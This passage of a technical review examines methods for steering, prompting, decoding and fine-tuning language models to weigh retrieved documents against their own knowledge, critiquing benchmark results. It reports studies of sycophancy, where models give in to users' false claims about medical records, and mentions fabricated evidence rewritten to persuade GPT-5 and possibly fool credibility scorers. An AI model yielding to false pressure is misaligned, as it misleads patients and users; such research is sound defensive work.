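However, the rescaling step can suppress good documents. If every document is sound and the scores are 9 and 10, they become 0 and 1, and the selected heads ignore the document that scored 9. The tests of CrAM always included at least one false article, so they could not measure this effect.

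### Learned gates: SHIFT and SPARK

CrAM relies on an outside scorer, but a gate can also learn its signal from the model's own activations. *SHIFT* (2026) introduced such a gate in June for conflicts in retrieval, and the November version was renamed *SPARK* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026).

Each transformer layer contains a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately and is thought to hold much of the model's factual knowledge. SPARK multiplies this network's output by

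g = 2σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the residual stream entering the network and σ is the logistic function. Each layer has its own trained weights w and constant b, while the model's own weights stay fixed. A g above 1 strengthens the contribution from parametric knowledge, so raising g has the opposite effect to raising α. Before training, g is 1 everywhere, so the model behaves as usual.

The training examples cover both kinds of conflict:

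1. Ask the model each question five times without a document, and keep the question if one answer appears at least three times.
2. If that answer is right, supply a related passage that does not contain it. The target is the model's own answer.
3. If that answer is wrong, supply a passage that supports the right answer. The target is the right answer.
4. Generate four replies to each example, reward those that match the target and follow the required format, and adjust the gates to make the better replies more likely.

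On test questions built the same way, Qwen3 8B's average F1 score (a measure of word overlap with the right answer) across six datasets rose from 40.5 to 52.0 when the model was right and the passage was wrong. When the passage was right and the model was wrong, the score stayed at 66.1. Knowledgeable-R1, which fine-tunes the model itself, scored 41.3 and 66.0 in these two cases. A constant vector that only made the model trust passages more or less would likely raise one score and lower the other.

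However, this test counts a passage as "wrong" if it lacks the model's answer, even if it doesn't give a false answer. One question was about which club based at Old Trafford the footballer Joe Ford had played for, and the passage described a different footballer, Peter Ford. The gates may have learned to recognise passages that don't answer the question, which is useful but easier than recognising false ones.

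The results on ConFiQA, whose passages contradict the model's knowledge, fit this explanation. SPARK raised the rate at which Qwen3 8B gave the passage's answer from 27.2% to 28.6% on single-step questions and from 21.3% to 30.3% on multi-step ones. The benchmark counts this as an improvement, but if the goal is the true answer, it suggests that SPARK made the model over-trust passages more.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from varying the gates between questions. When the gates were trained but then fixed, Qwen3 1.7B had an average F1 score of 60.2 on three ordinary question sets, compared with 69.1 for the full method. For Qwen3 8B, the scores were closer, at 78.3 and 79.2. Li, Huang and colleagues do not report this comparison for the two kinds of conflict. They found that a classifier using only the gate values could tell the two kinds apart with an AUC of 0.707, so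 the gates carry some information about the kind of conflict, but not enough to identify it reliably.

### Detecting pressure: Gated Activation Steering

Tripathi, Neupane and colleagues (2026), in *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering*, steer a model when a user makes a false claim about a patient's record or presses it to change its answer. They built the system as follows:

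1. Write pairs of replies to the same record and question. One reply sticks to the record, while the other invents a fact or gives in to the user. They used 140 training pairs for each behaviour.
2. Use probes to find attention heads that distinguish the two replies, and keep only heads whose removal changes the behaviour.
3. For each head, take the difference between its average outputs for the two kinds of reply.
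4. Train one detector for false claims and another for pressure. Each reads the user's latest message and gives a number from 0 to 1.
5. While the model writes its reply, add each direction to its heads in proportion to the matching detector's output. The push fades after the first few tokens.

The test used 200 patient records and four increasingly forceful user messages. If a record listed a patient under Medicine, for instance, the user might insist on Endocrinology, then claim to have checked, and finally say a doctor had confirmed it. Without steering, MedGemma 1.5 4B accepted the user's claim in 570 of 600 such conversations. With steering, it kept to the record longer in 551 and accepted the claim sooner in 12. Gemma 3 12B kept to the record longer in 487 and accepted the claim sooner in 48. On ordinary questions, the detector for false claims fired about 4% of the time and the detector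 for pressure about 2%.

This test was one-sided, so a vector that simply made the model stubborn could have scored well. Tripathi and colleagues compared the gated model with the unsteered one, but not with a model steered constantly by the same vectors, so the results do not show how much the gate contributed.

In another 100 tests, the model had supposedly given a wrong answer and the user asked it to check the record again. Gemma never denied a fact that was in the record, and MedGemma made two such denials. But MedGemma's false-claim detector averaged 0.99 on these valid requests, close to its maximum. The detector seems to have responded to the user contradicting the model rather than to the user being wrong. The models rarely denied the facts because the right answer was in the record. If a patient reported an allergy that was missing from the record, the same steering could make the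 model reject it.

He, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence*, use an extra call to have the model itself quote the parts of the prompt that contain user pressure and the parts that contain relevant information. Their method then lowers the model's attention to the pressure and raises its attention to the information. When a user and a passage supported different answers, the method reduced how often Qwen3.5 9B followed the user from 22.5% to 5.5% and increased how often it followed the passage from 44.0% to 58.2%.

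The choice of tokens mattered. With separate tests for users and passages, the model followed passages 54.1 points more often than it followed users. The gap was only 11.8 points when the method changed attention to randomly chosen tokens. The conflicting passages were false by design, and the researchers counted following them as correct, so the method changes which source has more influence but does not determine which source is right.

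### Steering stated confidence to match accuracy

A gate can also use an estimate of how likely the model is to be right. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), constant steering toward abstention raised the share of maths problems that a small Qwen3 model could solve but declined from about 1% to as much as 60% to 80%. Steering only at tokens where a probe of the model's knowledge gave a probability above one half prevented most of this increase.

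Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, vary the steering strength continuously to make the confidence a model states, such as "80%", match how often it is right. They found that activations contain a good estimate of accuracy, but in a direction almost unrelated to the one for stated confidence (cosine similarity below 0.04). Their pipeline has two stages.

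In the first stage, they sample 50 answers to each training question to measure accuracy, then train a linear probe to predict that accuracy from the activations at the end of the question. They then use validation questions to correct the probe's predictions if they are consistently too high or too low.

In the second stage, they ask the model how confident it is without asking it to solve the problem. They extract a steering vector by comparing high-confidence and low-confidence replies to the same question. They then try steering strengths from −2 to 2 on validation questions and measure the average confidence each produces. For a new question, they choose the strength whose average confidence matches the accuracy predicted by the probe. If the probe predicts 40%, they use the strength that usually makes the model say 40%.

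On a set of hard maths problems, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy fell from 14.9 to 3.7 points for Llama 3.1 8B, from 35.1 to 3.3 for Mistral 7B, and from 36.0 to 10.7 for Qwen2.5 7B. Miao and Ungar did not compare this with showing the user the probe's estimate, which would take less computation and might work just as well. They tested the full pipeline only on the kind of problem used to train the probe.

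#### From confidence to trust in a source

This pipeline calibrates a model's confidence in its own answers. It contains no source, so it can't calibrate trust in one. A version for documents would need an estimate of the source's reliability r as well as the model's own accuracy q. Under the earlier assumptions about evenly spread errors, the log-odds in favour of the document's answer over the model's own should be

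log[r / (1 − r)] − log[q / (1 − q)]

If r is 0.7 and q is 0.4, this gives log-odds of 1.25, or odds of 3.5 to 1 for the document. If q is 0.8, it gives −0.54, so the model should keep its answer. The gate would set α to move the model from its current log-odds to this target. To do this, the gate would need a steering vector for reliance on context and a curve showing how α changes the log-odds on real conflicts. The estimate of q should come from a prompt without the document, because the document might influence the estimate.

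No published method appears to combine all of these parts. Pham and Tran use the same two inputs without steering. Their system has the model state what it knows as separate notes, estimates how reliable each note is, and combines these estimates with a prior for how often the context is right. When Qwen3.5 35B could answer a question unaided but was given a wrong context, it answered correctly 8.2% of the time with an ordinary prompt and 67.0% of the time when it wrote notes. The benefit disappeared when the model lacked the relevant knowledge.

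### How gates fail

CrAM's credibility scores mostly reflect whether a passage agrees with what GPT-3.5 already knows, because the scoring prompt told GPT-3.5 to judge each passage from its own knowledge. Such a scorer could give a low score to a correct report about a recent event. Although GPT-3.5 also wrote the false articles, it distinguished them from the Wikipedia passages with an AUC of only 0.801.

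People can also write text to pass the check. Wan and colleagues rewrote fabricated evidence in a way that made it more persuasive to GPT-5, and their method might also work against a credibility scorer. Scoring the publisher instead of the text would make this harder, but would miss a false page on a reputable site.

A detector may learn patterns specific to its training dataset. SPARK's gates were trained on passages that lacked an answer, and Tripathi and colleagues' detectors were trained on users who openly contradicted a medical record. These detectors may miss a plausible error in a relevant passage or a polite user who is wrong. Results can also be sensitive to the threshold. In *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, loosening the gate improved truthfulness at first, but eventually let the steering affect maths problems again.

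Confident errors are the hardest to catch, because a gate that relies on the model's knowledge may miss the same falsehoods that the model accepts. In the worked example, suppose the wrong documents that the 80% gate misses are all among the 31.3% that the model accepts. The gate then steers on only 11.3 of those 31.3 points. If steering reverses the same share of acceptances as before, F falls only to 25.4%, and the loss at p = 0.5 is 0.187, worse than the constant vector's 0.175. A developer should therefore measure a gate's accuracy separately on the wrong documents that the unsteered model accepts.

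## Prompting, decoding and fine-tuning as alternatives to steering

Developers who use a closed model through an API cannot steer its activations, so they mostly have to change the prompt. Even with an open model, an added sentence in the prompt or a different decoding method may work as well as a steering vector. As with steering, the main question is whether each alternative helps the model distinguish true claims from false ones or only makes it more or less likely to accept any claim.

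### Prompting

An instruction adds only a few tokens to the prompt and can be used with any model. Wu and colleagues compared three wordings on GPT-4. The "strict" prompt required the model to adhere to the document, the standard one asked it to use the document, and the "loose" one invited it to apply "reasonable judgment" based on what it knew about the subject. GPT-4 followed documents less often with the loose prompt than with the strict one, especially when it had assigned a high probability to its prior answer. The loose wording seems to have made GPT-4 give more weight to its own confidence. The comparison does not separate correct documents from incorrect ones, so it cannot show whether the answers improved.

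Li and colleagues tried blunter system prompts, which restricted the model to the document, the user's statement or its own knowledge and told it to ignore everything else. With the own-knowledge prompt, Qwen3 8B in thinking mode kept 56.5% of its right answers when faced with wrong claims, up from 45.3%, and reportedly accepted right claims about as readily as before. That would raise d′ by about 0.3. With the user-only prompt, the share of right answers it kept fell to 33.2%.

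This result is odd, because a model that obeyed the own-knowledge instruction would have ignored correct claims too. Part of the explanation may be that Qwen3 wrote its reasoning under a general system prompt, with the claims in its context, and received the source instruction only when it had to pick an option. By then, its reasoning may already have incorporated a correct claim. But the pattern was similar with thinking switched off, so this can't fully explain the result.

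The usual weakness of instructions is that their effect varies between models. In Jeripity Venkata's tests, telling models to use their own knowledge nearly stopped Claude Sonnet 4.6 from adopting false answers, but had much less effect on DeepSeek V3. Developers have to test the wording again on every new model.

#### Warnings from a second model

Wan and colleagues add a warning about the evidence instead of an instruction. In their method, Deceptive Intent Shielding, an "analyst" model reads each piece of evidence and explains how it might change public belief in the claim. This explanation goes before the evidence in the prompt. The method requires an extra model call but no special access.

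With warnings from GPT-4.1 as the analyst, GPT-5's average belief in the hardest false claims fell from 3.91 to 2.81 on the five-point scale, still well above the 1.94 without any evidence. The warnings worked less well when GPT-5 wrote them itself (3.37) or when Qwen2.5-72B did (3.51). GPT-4.1 had also fabricated the evidence, which may have helped it spot the deception.

Every claim in this test was false, so a warning was always appropriate. The analyst is prompted to write one whenever the evidence implies that the claim is true, but good evidence for a true claim also does this, so the method may just make models more skeptical of everything. It also depends on the analyst's knowledge more than its name suggests. In one example, the fabricated evidence is an X-ray of a portrait that supposedly revealed Bonnie Prince Charlie in a dress. The analyst warns that no credible scholarship supports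 this. That is ordinary fact-checking, which would not help with a claim the analyst knew nothing about.

#### Prompting compared with steering

Direct comparisons of steering with prompting are scarce. In the "knob" experiment by Minder and colleagues, written instructions worked better than steering, but they had fine-tuned the model to follow those instructions. Lou and colleagues compared their vector with eight other methods, none of which was a plain prompt.

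### Choosing between two answers

If an API returns token probabilities, a developer can leave the model alone and choose between two of its answers. Wu and colleagues tested this on the three ClashEval models that provided them:

1. Ask the question without the document and record the average probability of the answer's tokens.
2. Ask again with the document and do the same.
3. Keep whichever answer has the higher average.

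Raw probabilities are a poor basis for this comparison because answers given with a document nearly always had high probabilities, while those given without one were spread almost evenly from low to high. Wu and colleagues therefore also compared each answer's percentile among answers of the same kind. An unaided answer with a high percentile can then rank above a document-based answer with a low percentile, even if the unaided answer's raw probability is lower.

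The table gives percentages for conflicts in which either the document or the prior answer was right. The lower two blocks give conditional rates, calculated by doubling the published bias figures.

| | No correction | Raw probabilities | Percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right final answer** | | | |
| GPT-4o | 61.5 | 69.3 | 75.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 53.9 | 59.6 | 70.1 |
| Llama-3 | 50.0 | 55.6 | 64.9 |
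| **Follows a wrong document** | | | |
| GPT-4o | 61 | 39 | 21 |
| GPT-3.5 | 63 | 51 | 22 |
| Llama-3 | 53 | 47 | 22 |
| **Keeps a wrong prior answer** | | | |
| GPT-4o | 4 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-3.5 | 6 | 11 | 29 |
| Llama-3 | 4 | 9 | 38 |

Much, but not all, of this is a shift in lean. Wu and colleagues also replaced GPT-4o's answers with its prior answers at random, until it kept wrong ones as often as under the percentile rule. This gave an accuracy of 57.5%, compared with 75.4% for the rule. The rule raised GPT-4o's d′ from 1.02 to between 1.4 and 1.7, depending on how the third answers were distributed, and moved its lean close to zero. Few of the methods covered so far have such good evidence of improved discrimination.

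The percentile rule tends to favour each source about equally often, however reliable the documents are, because both sets of percentiles run from 0 to 100. That suits ClashEval, whose published accuracy figures give the two kinds of conflict equal weight. If wrongly accepting a document is as bad as wrongly rejecting one, the rule would help GPT-4o only when fewer than roughly 70% to 85% of the documents in conflicts were right. With a curated drug reference, the rule would probably do harm unless the developer required a larger percentile gap before rejecting the document.

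The rule is also affected by the model's overconfidence. Llama-3, whose stated probabilities were far too high, kept 38% of its wrong answers. Long replies would be harder to compare, because most of their tokens are unrelated to the disputed fact. Wu and colleagues did not test the rule against steering.

### Changing the next-token probabilities

For each token, decoding methods run the model with and without the context, then combine the two sets of probabilities before choosing the token. This roughly doubles the computation and requires control over decoding, which few commercial APIs allow, but it doesn't change the weights or activations.

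#### CAD and AdaCAD

Context-aware decoding (CAD) exaggerates whatever difference the context made:

score = log p(with context) + α × [log p(with context) − log p(without context)]

When the context agrees with the model, there is no conflict to resolve, and a fixed α amplifies incidental differences between the two distributions. *AdaCAD* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) therefore sets α at each token to their Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap.

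Suppose a model gives answer A 70% and answer B 30% without a document, and gives each 50% with one. CAD with α = 1 raises B to 70%. AdaCAD sets α to the divergence between the two distributions, which is only 0.03 here, so B rises only to about 51%.

On TriviaQA, where the passages supported the right answer, CAD cut Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 85.7% to 40.2%, while AdaCAD cut it only to 82.5%. Across all models and six question-answering datasets, AdaCAD scored 2.4 points higher on average than ordinary decoding.

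That average includes NQ-Swap, where the expected answer is the false one. For Llama 3 8B, AdaCAD gained 14.5 points on NQ-Swap and lost 0.3 points on average across the other five datasets. If the goal is the true answer, the NQ-Swap gain means the model over-trusts the context more. AdaCAD's α is never negative, so the method can only push the model toward the context. This fits Pham and Tran's finding that AdaCAD gave many more wrong answers than ordinary prompting when the context was false.

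#### CK-PLUG

*Parameters vs. Context* (2025) introduced CK-PLUG, which can push either way. It measures how uncertain the model is about the next token, using entropy, and steps in only where the context has made the model less certain. For those tokens the score is

w × log p(without context) + (1 − w) × [log p(with context) − log p(without context)]

The weight w runs from 0 to 1, and higher values favour the model's own knowledge. The paper calls this weight α, so its sign is the reverse of the one used here. At w = 0.5, the terms without context cancel, and the tokens rank as they do in ordinary decoding.

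Given false passages on Natural Questions, Llama 3 8B gave its own answer 34.1% of the time under ordinary decoding, 7.3% at w = 0 and 57.6% at w = 1. It gave the passage's answer 43.9%, 63.5% and 22.5% of the time, respectively. Changing w can therefore shift how often the model follows the passage over a wide range, but these tests included no correct passages that fixed a wrong answer.

CK-PLUG can also set w automatically, as the entropy with context divided by the sum of the entropies with and without context. It intervenes only when the entropy is higher with context, so w always exceeds 0.5. This mode can therefore only push toward the model's own answer, unlike AdaCAD, which can only push toward the context. With ordinary retrieved passages, the automatic mode raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 45.2% to 46.5% on Natural Questions and from 43.1% to 46.7% on questions that combine several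 facts, but lowered it slightly on fact verification.

Because CK-PLUG relies on entropy, it can fail in two predictable ways. A persuasive false passage can make a model more certain of the wrong answer, and CK-PLUG then does not intervene. A correct passage that contradicts a confident error may make the model less certain, in which case the automatic mode favors the model's original wrong answer.

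#### Decoding compared with steering

Lou and colleagues ran CK-PLUG and their steering vector on the same data. Steering beat CK-PLUG in all 16 comparisons on NQ-Swap and MacNoise (four models, two datasets, both directions), by 0.8 to 7.4 points. Most of the margins were under 3 points, smaller than some of the differences they found when they moved the vector to another token. The passages were all false, so the comparison tests only how well each method shifts the model toward or away from the passage. They did not include AdaCAD as a baseline.

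### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it can train a model to respond differently to different sources. It requires open weights or a provider's fine-tuning service, plus examples with known answers.

#### Training on right and wrong claims

Li and colleagues fine-tuned two models on commonsense and arithmetic questions. "Standard" training used plain questions. "Mixed" training used 30% plain questions and 70% questions with claims from a user, a document or both, in varied combinations of right and wrong. The target was always the right answer. Each run used 10,000 examples and LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights, and took about two hours on H100 GPUs.

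The d′ and c values below are calculated from the published rates, counting every lost right answer as accepting the wrong claim.

| | Keeps right answer | Accepts right claim | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3 8B** | | | | |
| Before | 25% | 86% | 0.41 | −0.88 |
| Standard | 38% | 79% | 0.50 | −0.56 |
| Mixed | 59% | 65% | 0.61 | −0.08 |
| **Qwen3 8B** | | | | |
| Before | 18% | 92% | 0.49 | −1.16 |
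| Standard | 31% | 88% | 0.68 | −0.84 |
| Mixed | 67% | 65% | 0.83 | +0.03 |

Li and colleagues describe the mixed training as a move from "impressionable" to "selective". The training did improve discrimination, but its larger effect was to make the model less willing to accept claims in general. Qwen3 became 27 percentage points less likely to accept a correction. If wrongly accepting a claim is as bad as wrongly rejecting one, the training helps overall only if fewer than about 64% of the claims that conflict with the model's answer are right.

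The comparison is slightly unfair to the trained models. Qwen3's unaided accuracy rose from 66.1% to 74.6% after training, so it may have been harder to correct on the questions it still got wrong. General ability changed little, with scores on two other benchmarks changing by between −0.9 and +2.1 points.

#### RW-Steering

Despite its name, RW-Steering is a fine-tuning method that uses no steering vector or α. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025, *Context Engineering for Trustworthiness*) named it after the Rescorla–Wagner model, a theory of how animals learn associations.

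They built prompts that mix relevant passages with fake news, false statements, hate speech or private data. They trained the model to judge which passages are inappropriate, then give an answer that ignores them. They then added examples with at most three inappropriate passages, because a few did disproportionate damage. One fake news item among twenty accurate passages lowered GPT-4o's response quality by 23%.

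The reported gain of 39.8% is the best model's average across different shares of bad passages, and it appears to be a relative increase. "Response quality" averages two scores from a GPT-4o judge, one for similarity to a reference answer and one for the absence of inappropriate material. For Qwen2, the published scores average 55.8 before training and 76.2 after it, a rise of 20 points, or 36%.

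Plain fine-tuning did about as well as RW-Steering when the share of bad passages matched the share in training. When the shares differed, plain fine-tuning sometimes left the model worse than before. RW-Steering kept Qwen2's score between 74 and 78 at every share from 0% to 95%. The score with no bad passages also rose, from 74.1 to 77.6, so the training did not simply make the model ignore its context.

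This is decent evidence that a model can learn to separate good passages from bad ones. But hate speech and private data are easier to recognise than a wrong dose in an otherwise sound document. Wang, Liu and colleagues scored the answers the models gave without any context, but did not break down their results by whether those answers were right, so their published scores do not give rates of over-trust or under-trust.

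Neither fine-tuning study includes a steering baseline. The closest comparison involves SPARK, whose learned gates beat a fine-tuned model only when the passage was unhelpful.

### Which method to try first

No published study appears to have compared prompting, fine-tuning and steering on the same test with both correct and incorrect documents. The choice therefore depends mostly on access to the model and the kind of error it makes. If the model mainly trusts documents too much or too little overall, an instruction is the easiest thing to try, and steering makes sense on an open model when no wording gives enough control. If the model has trouble telling correct documents from incorrect ones, answer selection and mixed fine-tuning are better supported by evidence than a constant steering vector.

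| Method | Access needed | Cost | Reversible? | Effect on lean | Effect on discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Instruction in the prompt** | Any API | A few tokens | Yes | Either way; varies by model | Possible small gain in one test |
| **Warning from a second model** | Any API | Extra model call | Yes | Toward skepticism | Unknown |
| **Choosing between two answers** | Token probabilities | Two replies per question | Yes | Toward the prior answer | Better in all three models tested |
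| **AdaCAD** | Control of decoding | About double the computation | Yes | Toward the context | Unknown |
| **CK-PLUG** | Control of decoding | About double the computation | Yes | Either way | Unknown |
| **Mixed fine-tuning** | Weights or a tuning service | Labelled examples and GPU hours | Only by restoring the old weights | Toward skepticism in Li and colleagues' tests | Modest gain |
| **Constant steering vector** | Activations | Low once extracted | Yes, with α = 0 | Either way | Usually little change, sometimes a loss |

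## Checking that a correction holds beyond one benchmark

A steering vector can raise a benchmark score without making the model better at judging documents. A developer building a correction chooses contrast pairs, a layer, a sign, a strength and a scoring rule, and each choice can be tuned to the benchmark instead of the behaviour.

### Where overfitting enters

A vector captures whatever differs between the two halves of the contrast pairs. If every passage is short, false and on the right subject, the vector may work only on passages like that. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, found that vectors steer better when the two groups of examples are well separated in activation space. *What Can We Actually Steer?* found no such relation, so the matter is unsettled. Good separation also doesn't show that a vector captures trust,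 because prompts with a passage probably separate well from prompts without one, whether or not the model treats the passage as true.

Choosing the layer by its test score can make a correction look better than it is, because the highest score may be partly luck. Suppose a developer tries 30 layers at 5 strengths on 200 questions, and none of the 150 settings changes the true accuracy of 50%. Each score has a standard error of 3.5 points, so if the scores were independent, the best one would be about 9 points too high. Scores from neighbouring layers are correlated, so the real inflation is smaller, but the developer needs to test the chosen setting on new questions to find out how much of the gain was luck.

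Whether a model leans toward its own knowledge or the passage depends on the test, as it did for Llama, Gemma and Mistral between NQ-Swap and MacNoise, so a steering strength chosen on one test can have the wrong sign on another. People can also get the sign wrong by confusing which direction is positive. Lou and colleagues define a positive strength as favouring the model's own knowledge, yet their examples from one retrieval benchmark list positive strengths for replies that switched to the passage's answer. Testing the vector on a few familiar questions would show which way it pushes.

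The best steering strength may be close to a harmful one. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), steering made Gemma 3 27B faithful to the supplied document in 93% of 100 test cases, up from 76%. In a finer sweep of strengths on fewer cases, the effect collapsed at about twice the best strength. A strength close to the point of collapse on one benchmark could be too high for another.

The scoring rule can make indiscriminate trust or distrust look like progress. On a one-sided test such as NQ-Swap, a vector that made the model ignore every passage would score very well if the rule rewarded answers from memory, as would one that made the model believe every passage if the rule rewarded answers from the passage.

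### From NQ-Swap to other conflict tests

To test whether their vectors work beyond NQ-Swap, Lou and colleagues applied each model's vector and strength from that dataset to four others without refitting. The table gives the percentage of replies with the intended answer before and after steering.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Toward the model's own answer** | | | | |
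| ParaConflict | 15.8 → 83.9 | 2.4 → 27.4 | 27.6 → 92.8 | 3.4 → 21.4 |
| MacNoise | 46.2 → 60.0 | 50.4 → 56.4 | 45.5 → 77.6 | 51.0 → 61.6 |
| MemoTrap | 66.7 → 75.4 | 83.8 → 85.8 | 76.1 → 78.8 | 70.3 → 83.5 |
| CounterFact | 35.7 → 38.9 | 26.3 → 39.8 | 48.0 → 76.8 | 32.4 → 45.5 |
| **Toward the supplied answer** | | | | |
| ParaConflict | 81.4 → 90.8 | 95.8 → 96.5 | 70.4 → 92.8 | 92.9 → 94.7 |
| MacNoise | 27.0 → 34.1 | 22.6 → 33.7 | 25.6 → 43.0 | 23.8 → 45.0 |
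| MemoTrap | 30.0 → 53.3 | 5.3 → 13.4 | 16.2 → 20.2 | 27.5 → 48.4 |
| CounterFact | 60.0 → 60.7 | 67.1 → 72.7 | 48.1 → 73.3 | 65.2 → 71.9 |

All 32 results moved in the intended direction, so the vectors' effect is not limited to NQ-Swap. In seven of the eight MacNoise comparisons, the imported vector did at least as well as the paper's result for steering within MacNoise. Vectors learned from one kind of fact in CounterFact, such as a person's religion, also affected answers about other kinds, such as the sport they play.

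The size of the effect was much harder to predict from the 23-point gain on NQ-Swap. Steering raised Llama's use of its own answers from 15.8% to 83.9% on ParaConflict, but only from 35.7% to 38.9% on CounterFact.

Some of these gains may also come from leaving out broken replies. For Llama, the paper separately lists the number of valid replies at each "selected" strength. These figures probably come from other runs, because the success rates are higher than in the table above and the strengths differ between datasets, although the paper describes them as carried over from NQ-Swap. If the rates are shares of valid replies, as assumed earlier for MacNoise, the last column below shows successes as a share of all questions.

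| | Unsteered | Steered, % of valid | Steered, % of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Toward the model's own answer** | | | |
| ParaConflict | 15.9 | 85.6 | 84.4 |
| MemoTrap | 67.0 | 85.6 | 63.8 |
| CounterFact | 36.1 | 48.1 | 34.9 |
| **Toward the supplied answer** | | | |
| ParaConflict | 81.8 | 98.8 | 74.6 |
| MemoTrap | 30.1 | 58.0 | 53.1 |
| CounterFact | 60.8 | 63.0 | 58.5 |

In four of the six rows, the steered model gave the intended answer to fewer questions than the unsteered model did. Only the large gains, on ParaConflict in one direction and MemoTrap in the other, remain when the denominator changes.

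None of the four datasets tests both whether a model rejects false claims and whether it accepts true ones. In three of them, the supplied answer is always false. The fourth, MemoTrap, contains an instruction instead of a claim, so a model that gives the familiar ending has ignored the request. The transfer test still counts that ending as a success when the vectors steer toward the model's own answer. The results therefore show that the vectors shift reliance on the prompt in many settings, but not whether they improve trust in any of them.

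### RGB and CRAG

Lou and colleagues also steered the models toward the context on longer tasks, including two retrieval benchmarks. The gains were large on RGB and small on CRAG.

| | RGB | CRAG |
|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | 62.0 → 82.0 | 23.7 → 25.8 |
| **Qwen3 8B** | 72.0 → 79.0 | 27.5 → 30.0 |
| **Gemma 2 9B** | 71.0 → 88.0 | 26.6 → 27.7 |
| **Mistral 7B** | 81.0 → 86.0 | 27.3 → 28.5 |

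The part of RGB used here has 100 questions, each with up to three passages that support a false answer, and the scorer gives credit for that false answer. In one example, the unsteered model named Joe Biden as the winner of the 2020 US presidential election and the steered model named Donald Trump, which counted as an improvement. In another, steering changed the release date of GPT-3 from June 2020 to June 2010, which also counted as an improvement.

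A model that always answered from the passage would score 100% on this test. Llama's 20-point gain could mean that steering made it better at using good evidence, or only that steering made it more likely to follow any passage, reliable or not. The test has no questions that would distinguish the two. The paper's own audit describes the RGB gain as adherence to synthetic counterfactuals and notes that there was no matched group of questions without a conflict.

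CRAG is closer to ordinary retrieval because it supplies snippets from web pages, some of them outdated, noisy or only partly relevant. Steering corrected some mistakes, such as Abraham Lincoln's age at his inauguration (from 51 to 52). But Llama's gain of 2.1 points is only about 10 of the 500 questions, and the paper gives a margin of roughly one point on each score. The results also don't separate questions with sound snippets from those with misleading ones, so the model could be relying more on both and still show a small net gain.

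The remaining tasks tested memory of long conversations and how well the model follows formatting rules. Llama's score rose from 8.5 to 13.2 on one memory benchmark, LoCoMo, and from 33.6 to 35.0 on the instruction benchmark IFEval. Relying more on the prompt is appropriate in these tasks because the prompt is the only source of the answer or the rule. The gains are useful, but they are not evidence about trust in doubtful sources.

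### Questions without a conflict

Lou and colleagues' vectors also lowered accuracy on questions without a conflict. The table shows the steered model's accuracy on each dataset, using only questions that the unsteered model answered correctly.

| | Unsteered | Steered toward own knowledge | Steered toward context |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ParaConflict** | 100 | 98.0 | 85.5 |
| **MacNoise** | 100 | 80.8 | 86.7 |
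| **MemoTrap** | 100 | 84.2 | 91.1 |
| **CounterFact** | 100 | 88.8 | 91.7 |

In the worst case, steering the model toward its parametric knowledge made it lose almost a fifth of that knowledge. The vector is therefore hard to describe as simply strengthening parametric knowledge.

However, the 100% baseline exaggerates the net loss in accuracy, because steering could break correct answers but had no wrong ones to fix. On an ordinary mix of questions, some accidental corrections would offset the losses. A random vector of the same strength would also have broken some answers, so without that comparison we can't tell how much of the damage is specific to this direction.

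### Passages that distract

Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, offer a broader way to look for side effects. They separate a vector's intended effect from three kinds of specificity:

- **General specificity** means that the model keeps its fluency and its scores on unrelated tasks.
- **Control specificity** means that it keeps a closely related behaviour that should not change.
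- **Robust specificity** means that this related behaviour also survives in harder conditions.

A correction for reliance on documents should make the model follow an updated passage that contradicts its original answer. The model should also answer correctly from memory when there is no passage. A harder condition adds a passage that is on the subject but does not answer the question. For example, one question is who won the US college basketball championship in 1994. The model's original answer is Arkansas, the updated passage names Duke, and the distracting passage says that Kentucky won in 1996.

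Goyal and Daumé built vectors from 256 NQ-Swap examples with five methods and tested four models on 500 questions per condition. For four of the methods, they also added explicit control examples in which the model answers from memory without a passage. For the fifth, they controlled the vector by removing the part that overlaps with a separate direction for the behaviour to be kept.

The table shows the results for the difference of means, in percent. The last column, calculated from the two before it, shows how much the distracting passage lowers accuracy.

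| | Follows updated passage | Right with no passage | Right with distractor | Cost of distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | 35 → 52 | 49 → 48 | 46 → 25 | 3 → 23 |
| **Qwen2.5 7B** | 55 → 80 | 42 → 40 | 25 → 4 | 17 → 36 |
| **Llama 3.2 3B** | 52 → 62 | 32 → 27 | 22 → 4 | 10 → 23 |
| **Gemma 2 2B** | 55 → 69 | 18 → 20 | 14 → 1 | 4 → 19 |

The other methods gave similar results. Across all 20 combinations of method and model, the rate of following the updated passage rose by 8 to 27 points. Accuracy without a passage changed by −7 to +5 points, but accuracy with a distractor fell by 10 to 25 points every time. Scores on general benchmarks mostly held up. The main exception was training the vector directly on the desired replies, which cut Llama 3.1 8B's MMLU score from 55% to 28%.

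These losses matter whether the user wants the true answer or the passage's answer. Naming Kentucky as the 1994 champion is wrong in both cases, because the claim is false and does not appear in the passage.

The contrast pairs probably explain the failure. Every updated passage contained an answer to its question, so nothing in the data distinguished relying on a passage from relying on a relevant passage. The controls didn't help because they covered only questions without a passage. Goyal and Daumé also chose the strength by balancing the intended effect against the related behaviour in ordinary conditions, so the tuning did not penalise settings that made distractors more harmful.

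The scores count only exact matches with the original answer, so they don't show how often the steered models adopted the distractor and how often they gave some other reply. A developer repeating the test should record these separately, because a model that asks for clarification has not made the same mistake as one that answers "Kentucky".

The unchanged accuracy without a passage seems to conflict with the losses of up to 19 points that Lou and colleagues found. The choice of questions may explain part of the difference. Llama 3.1 8B started at 49% in this test, so steering could correct wrong answers as well as spoil right ones, and the two effects may have offset each other.

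### Why one transfer test can mislead

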